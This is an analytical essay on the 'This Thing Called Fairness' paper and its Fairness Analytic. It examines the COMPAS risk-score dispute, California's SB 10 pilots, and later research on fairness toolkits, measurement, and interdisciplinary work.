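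ProPublica and Northpointe both focused on the scores themselves. In Christin's fieldwork, however, some probation officers practised "criteria tinkering", changing the inputs until the tool produced the score they thought a defendant should have. Those officers might just tinker with a better formula in a different way. Equalising the error rates would also make no difference if the judge ignores the scores.

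Interviews can show that such things happen but not how often, or whether they happened in Broward County. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) states that defendants classified as high-risk are much more likely to be in jail before trial. Judges may be following the scores, but the pattern could also appear if they ignored the scores and reacted to the same criminal records.

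The court's rules also determine how much harm a wrong score does. If the court automatically releases people with low scores and gives everyone else a hearing, the 200 wrongly flagged people in group A can still argue for release. If it automatically detains people with high scores, those 200 go to jail, even though the tool's error rates are the same in both cases.

Chouldechova showed that, among people who don't reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups equals the extra penalty for a high-risk label multiplied by the difference in false-positive rates, so the penalties are equal on average if the label adds nothing. If the label adds 100 days in jail, people in group A with no new arrest spend an average of about 23 more days there than those in group B.

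Mulligan and colleagues also propose looking beyond the scores for ways to serve both sides' interests, such as sending defendants court-date reminders. Reminders could help people appear in court, but the dispute was about the risk of re-arrest. COMPAS has a separate score for failure to appear, which ProPublica did not analyse. The paper itself warns against using a tool built to predict one of these risks to assess the other.

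### What the questions add to the theorem

Long before the Fairness Analytic appeared, people had recognised that the two sides meant different things by fairness. In October 2016 The Washington Post published an analysis which found that the dispute centred on "a subtle ethical question" about the meaning of fairness. Kleinberg and colleagues had already matched each side to its mathematical criterion. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues complained that such discussions lacked conceptual precision, and they distinguished at least six kinds of fairness.

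The analytic is more useful for issues that the theorem leaves out, such as a defendant's right to see and contest a score, or the possibility that a judge will ignore the score. The theorem also concerns how errors differ between groups, and doesn't address how many errors of each kind a court should accept.

That last issue comes up under *relationship to justice*. Mulligan and colleagues cite Blackstone's ratio, the principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and infer that risk assessments should err towards release. But Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false positive, which would favour detention. People who want equal error rates could still disagree about whether to err towards release or detention.

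The paper's case study omits a problem that the unnamed row about groups helps reveal. ProPublica found that about 61% of men with a "high" score reoffended within two years, compared with about 48% of women with that score. Broward's use of COMPAS was therefore unfair to women by Northpointe's own standard, that a score should mean the same risk for everyone. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county didn't use it. The public argument was about race, but someone who asked which groups to compare might have noticed this problem.

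The case study is weak evidence that the analytic would have improved the dispute. Mulligan and colleagues filled in the answers themselves, three years later and with the theorem already known, and report no check with ProPublica, Northpointe or the Broward courts. They show that an outsider can use the questions to organise a dispute, but not that the participants would have accepted the answers or argued less. Some of the disagreement may also have been deliberate. Hamilton's (2019) study of the language each side used treats the choice of error measure as a rhetorical strategy. Mulligan and colleagues think the analytic is most useful early in a project, and hoped to try it on pilot programmes in California.

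### Does "formal equality" rule out equal error rates?

The retrospective analysis also contains a mathematical mistake. Mulligan and colleagues write that the demand for formal equality "cannot be squared mathematically" with the demand for equal error rates, and cite Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues. They describe formal equality as blindness to variables such as race and gender, except where these relate to risk in the historical data. But the cited theorems are about how equal error rates conflict with predictive value and calibration, not with blindness. Chouldechova's proof allows race as an input. The scoring rule in Kleinberg and colleagues' proof doesn't use a person's group, but this isn't what causes the conflict.

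A tool can be blind to race and have equal error rates. Suppose that in both groups A and B, 60% of people with a new arrest have a previous conviction, compared with 20% of everyone else. A tool that flags everyone with a previous conviction does not use race, and it has a false-negative rate of 40% and a false-positive rate of 20% in both groups, despite their different base rates. However, the risk of a new arrest among flagged people is 75% in group A and 56% in group B. Real data will rarely fit this pattern, but it is mathematically possible.

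The exception for historical risk might make the paper's sentence correct. If formal equality means that a score must reflect measured risk equally well for everyone, it is close to calibration and the theorems apply. But this meaning differs from blindness, and the appendix adds another by defining formal equality as "to each person an equal share". "This Thing Called Fairness" therefore uses one term for several ideas, which is the problem the paper is about.

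The result closest to their claim comes from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who looked for the rule that best balances preventing violent crime against limiting detention. That rule uses one risk cutoff for everyone. If false-positive rates must also be equal across races, the best rule generally needs a different cutoff for each race. For example, courts might detain white defendants who score above 4 but black defendants only if they score above 6.

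A single standard conflicts with equal error rates only for a court that insists on the best rule by that measure. A lawyer who shares Justice Thomas's view would reject separate cutoffs as disparate treatment, but could consistently support a race-blind tool with more equal error rates if the court were willing to give up some public safety or detain more people.

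## How others have used the paper, and rival explanations of the confusion

In 2019, Mulligan and colleagues had a chance in California to try the analytic before a dispute began. The state legislature had passed SB 10, a law replacing money bail with risk assessments, and funded pilot projects in 16 counties to test the assessment tools and check them for bias. One of the authors hoped to use the analytic to influence how the counties designed and evaluated the pilots, and to report on the experience later.

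### The planned test in California

Asking the analytic's questions could have brought up several choices that SB 10 left open. Local courts would have had a lot of freedom over their risk tools, but the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, would have set the overall rules, including common risk thresholds. Mulligan and colleagues point out that common thresholds produce a kind of unfairness if base rates differ between counties.

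The arithmetic of the COMPAS dispute applies to counties as well as to races. In counties with a higher base rate of rearrest, a tool could wrongly flag a larger share of the people who are not rearrested. A higher threshold in those counties would narrow the gap, but two defendants with the same estimated risk might then be treated differently because of where they were arrested. To answer the analytic's question about *scope*, a project team would have to decide whether fairness requires one rule for the whole state.

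SB 10 also left the final decision to the judge. Mulligan and colleagues doubted that this would resolve much, because judges might exercise less discretion once they had a score. They suggest using the question about *time*. A team could treat the written policy as proof that judges are independent, or it could measure how independently they decide once the tool is in use. If judges mostly follow the scores, training or a different way of displaying the scores might help more than another legal rule.

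California voters rejected SB 10 in November 2020, by about 56% to 44%, so the law never took effect. The pilots had separate funding and went ahead, so the vote alone did not rule out the planned test. But the 2019 paper describes the test only as a hope. Its examples show what issues people in a county courthouse could raise by using the questions, but not whether they would have raised them or changed a decision as a result. None of the later studies discussed below tried the analytic with a working team either.

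### Citing the paper without using the tool

Researchers can cite the paper to show that fairness is contested, build on its argument, or apply its table of questions. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) cite it, alongside other work, to support the points that people may dispute which definition of fairness is appropriate and that fairness depends on procedure and context. They don't use the paper's analytic, but their experiment gives some idea of whether practitioners need something like it.

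Deng and colleagues asked eleven people who work with machine learning to build a model for deciding which Portuguese secondary-school pupils needed extra tutoring. The researchers then watched them try Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, two software toolkits that calculate fairness criteria and adjust models to meet them. Seven participants tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring attributes such as sex, but none of them considered whether the remaining data might carry the same information. Most participants copied example code from the documentation, and only one tried to reason through what a particular choice of criterion or sensitive attribute would imply.

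The toolkits also changed the problem people were trying to solve. Seven participants had planned to predict a number, but five of them switched to sorting pupils into categories because the toolkits supported this better. A school could use a predicted grade to give each pupil help in proportion to need, whereas categories require a cutoff, and pupils just above it get nothing. The switch supports the worry of Mulligan and colleagues that people stop noticing a choice once engineers have built it into a tool, although these participants were first-time users doing an exercise.

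Deng and colleagues also surveyed practitioners anonymously. Of the 27 who said which experts they would consult about a fairness problem, 21 chose legal and regulatory experts and 20 chose experts in the business. Practitioners apparently already want to talk to other professions. But they mostly asked for charts and reports to show to colleagues who aren't engineers, and 14 of 24 said they would look for the fastest available solution. It may be hard to persuade them to use a table of 18 questions with no right answers.

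A few of the questions might work better if they appeared in the software when someone has to pick a criterion. Deng and colleagues suggest something similar, including warnings about common mistakes and a prompt to consider whether the team should build a model at all.

### Are people measuring badly, or measuring different things?

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain the confusion with ideas from the quantitative social sciences. A *construct* is something that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness, and its *operationalization* is the observable measure that stands in for it, such as a change in pupils' test scores. They argue that computer scientists tend to treat the two as the same, and that many of the harms discussed in fairness research come from mismatches between them.

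They give the example of Universal Credit, a British benefits system that calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived within a one-month window. A claimant who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. Everyone can agree on what "monthly income" means here, so the problem is the measurement, and a better calculation would fix it.

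Jacobs and Wallach think the argument over COMPAS was a dispute about values. Northpointe and ProPublica used different statistics because they had different ideas of what fairness is, so better statistics could not settle it. Putting the dispute in mathematical terms hid the choice between those ideas from the people it was most likely to affect.

This distinction helps tell a mix-up over words from a real conflict, a problem that Mulligan and colleagues leave open. It suggests asking each side what its number is supposed to measure, and then whether the other side's number might measure it better. Evidence can settle the argument if both sides want to know the same thing, but otherwise they have to argue about what matters.

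Measurement theory can also help a team find mistakes that it could miss when using the analytic. Jacobs and Wallach discuss models that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. The models used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how much care the patient needed, but people with poor access to care cost less, however ill they are. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were black. A team could fill in the whole analytic, agree that the *target* was care according to need, and still build this model. The team might notice the problem if it applied the usual tests of a measure, which include checking whether the measure covers everything in the concept and how people are affected when an institution relies on it.

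Jacobs and Wallach also call fairness essentially contested, but they cite the 2016 article on privacy for the idea and do not cite "This Thing Called Fairness". They were in contact with the same group, since they thank Kroll for feedback, but they make a parallel argument rather than building directly on the 2019 paper.

The two papers disagree most over the role of disciplines. One dispute that Jacobs and Wallach analyse was among computer scientists, some of whom objected that a system can treat groups equally and still harm individuals within them. Jacobs and Wallach see this as a disagreement about how much individual experiences should count, which can arise even among people with the same training. In their account, training affects whether people recognise such a disagreement. Computer scientists who have never learned to separate a construct from its measure are likely to mistake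 an argument about values for one about formulas.

A study could compare these explanations by asking lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists to judge the same cases and say what they think fairness is for. If people who agree about its purpose still judge the cases differently by profession, that would support Mulligan and colleagues. If profession makes little difference among them, Jacobs and Wallach are probably closer to the truth.

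Both papers infer what people value from the statistic they choose, which is risky because people may choose a statistic for practical reasons. The participants who changed their prediction problem did so to suit a toolkit, not to express a theory of fairness or the outlook of their discipline. Some of the apparent disagreement about fairness in real systems may likewise come from what the software makes easy.

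### Time, money and careers

People who understand each other's ideas of fairness may still be unable to act on them. Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024), in *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe who work on fair AI, most of them collaborators in an EU project on interdisciplinary methods. They argue that the gap between technical and socially oriented research comes from how institutions organise research, and "not (only)" from different ways of thinking. A project has to suit the available staff and equipment as well as the demands of funders, partners and publishers. Adding interviews or a social scientist requires more planning.

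The interviewees described many compromises. One wanted to know how users would perceive a system, but asked colleagues to stand in for the users to avoid recruiting them. Another had PhD students carry out "short ethnographic studies" at partner organisations. Ethnographers usually spend a long time getting to know a place, but these students had several days and no formal training. Others talked about having to find work for their existing staff, or the pressure to keep publishing.

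In one project with a bank, the researchers could have built separate models to predict whether a borrower would default within six months, within a year and so on, so that staff could choose the period they preferred. The company's budget couldn't cover building and maintaining several models. The analytic includes the question of when to measure fairness, but discussing timing would probably have changed little here, because the researchers already knew the alternatives and couldn't pay for them. Another interviewee already understood the point that the analytic is supposed to bring out, remarking that "everyone has a different understanding of what is fair and what is not".

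The interviews also contain evidence for the disciplinary explanation. A professor in Belgium thought that computer scientists should concentrate on computational and statistical questions rather than "political ones". Extra funding might not change that view. Lack of time is also a more comfortable explanation to give an interviewer than lack of interest. Fahimi and colleagues acknowledge that people may rationalise events in hindsight, and they did not interview the social scientists on the other side of the disciplinary divide.

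Their findings mostly add to the 2019 paper. Mulligan and colleagues call their overview and analytic "necessary, but insufficient", and say that the analytic's usefulness will depend on factors such as training, meetings and funding. The two groups might still disagree about what to pay for first. A trial could give project teams the analytic, paid time with a social scientist, both or neither, and then compare how much their designs changed. If the analytic made a difference only to teams that also had the paid time, money would be the more urgent problem.

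### Should people try to clear up the confusion?

Moats, Holtrop and colleagues (2025), in *Making problems*, object to treating differences between disciplines as an obstacle. They list the 2019 paper among proposals to "surface and settle" such tensions. They would rather researchers spent time in the tensions and sometimes provoked them, because they think friction between ways of thinking leads people to better questions. They add that settling definitions in advance favours disciplines that start from first principles over those that work up from observation.

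Their main evidence is their own project, in which sociologists, philosophers and specialists in the quantitative study of science, among others, tried to map research on AI ethics. At one meeting David Moats said he had not managed to make a map that "works", and Ludo Waltman asked what he meant. Moats had been looking for separate clusters of papers that might reveal controversies, while Waltman was interested in broad patterns. The conversation led them to stop treating the maps as a way to reveal the truth about the field and instead use them to start discussions among its researchers. A shared glossary would probably not have helped, because nobody would have thought to define "works".

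Moats and colleagues then showed their maps to two focus groups of researchers and practitioners. One participant recalled asking people to define some overloaded terms. A social scientist had replied that they should leave the terms open so that everybody could connect with them, which the participant took to be "the point where the discussion ends". Another participant, also a social scientist, was annoyed by the story and said that working out where things are unclear is part of the process.

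The participants disagreed about whether to define terms at all. Using the analytic means taking a side, because it requires people to spell out what they mean. Someone who thinks leaving a term open keeps more people in the conversation could reasonably object to filling in the analytic at the start of a project.

Mulligan and colleagues hope that a team might agree on a meaning for a particular project, but they also want to support "meaningful contestation" and collaboration without consensus, so the charge that they want to settle differences is only half right. Moats and colleagues needed temporary agreements too. A simple search for papers on AI and ethics had found only 1,287, and they disagreed about what to do instead. They eventually scored each search term from 1 to 5 for relevance and collected 5,455 papers, without resolving their disagreement about how to define the field.

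Their experience may not transfer well to other projects, because most of the team worked part-time and without deadlines on what they call a "passion project". The computer scientists in the interviews did not have that freedom. Researchers can leave the meaning of "interdisciplinarity" open for a year with little harm, but a court that uses risk scores needs a threshold on the first day. If nobody discusses what it should be, whoever configures the software will choose it.

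Moats and colleagues also had no comparison project that began with shared definitions. A useful study would compare teams that answer the analytic's questions at the start with teams that turn to them only after a disagreement. If the second group changed its view of the problem more often, that would support Moats and colleagues' argument about timing, but it would not be a reason to abandon the questions.

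### When confusion suits one side

All these explanations assume that people are trying to understand one another, or would if they had the time. Two speakers at a Toronto conference in 2021 were more concerned with power. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Mitigating bias in algorithmic decision-making calls for an interdisciplinary effort*, Mulligan said that "engineering logics" tend to dominate discussions of how to measure and regulate the harms of algorithms, sometimes displacing ethical or legal concerns. The 2019 paper raises the same worry but is mainly about misunderstanding. A team dominated by engineers could use the paper's analytic to understand everybody's position perfectly and still let the engineers decide.

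The other speaker, the Berkeley computer scientist Moritz Hardt, argued that companies had exploited the lack of agreement among researchers. A company can choose a fairness criterion that its product happens to meet and use it to answer critics who care about another. Calibration is especially convenient because research from Hardt's lab indicates that models tend to come close to satisfying it even when nobody has tried to make them fair. The Schwartz Reisman Institute presents Northpointe's defence of COMPAS as an example.

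Northpointe had an interest in that defence, but this doesn't show that the company was insincere. Judges do need a score to mean the same thing for every defendant. Comparing how one company defends several products would give better evidence of its motives. If it cites calibration for one product and equal error rates for a similar one, depending on which test each product passes, it is probably choosing its definition to suit itself. It is more likely to believe in a criterion that it keeps to even when its own product fails. Outsiders could use the analytic to ask for the reasons behind such a choice, but the company might not answer honestly.
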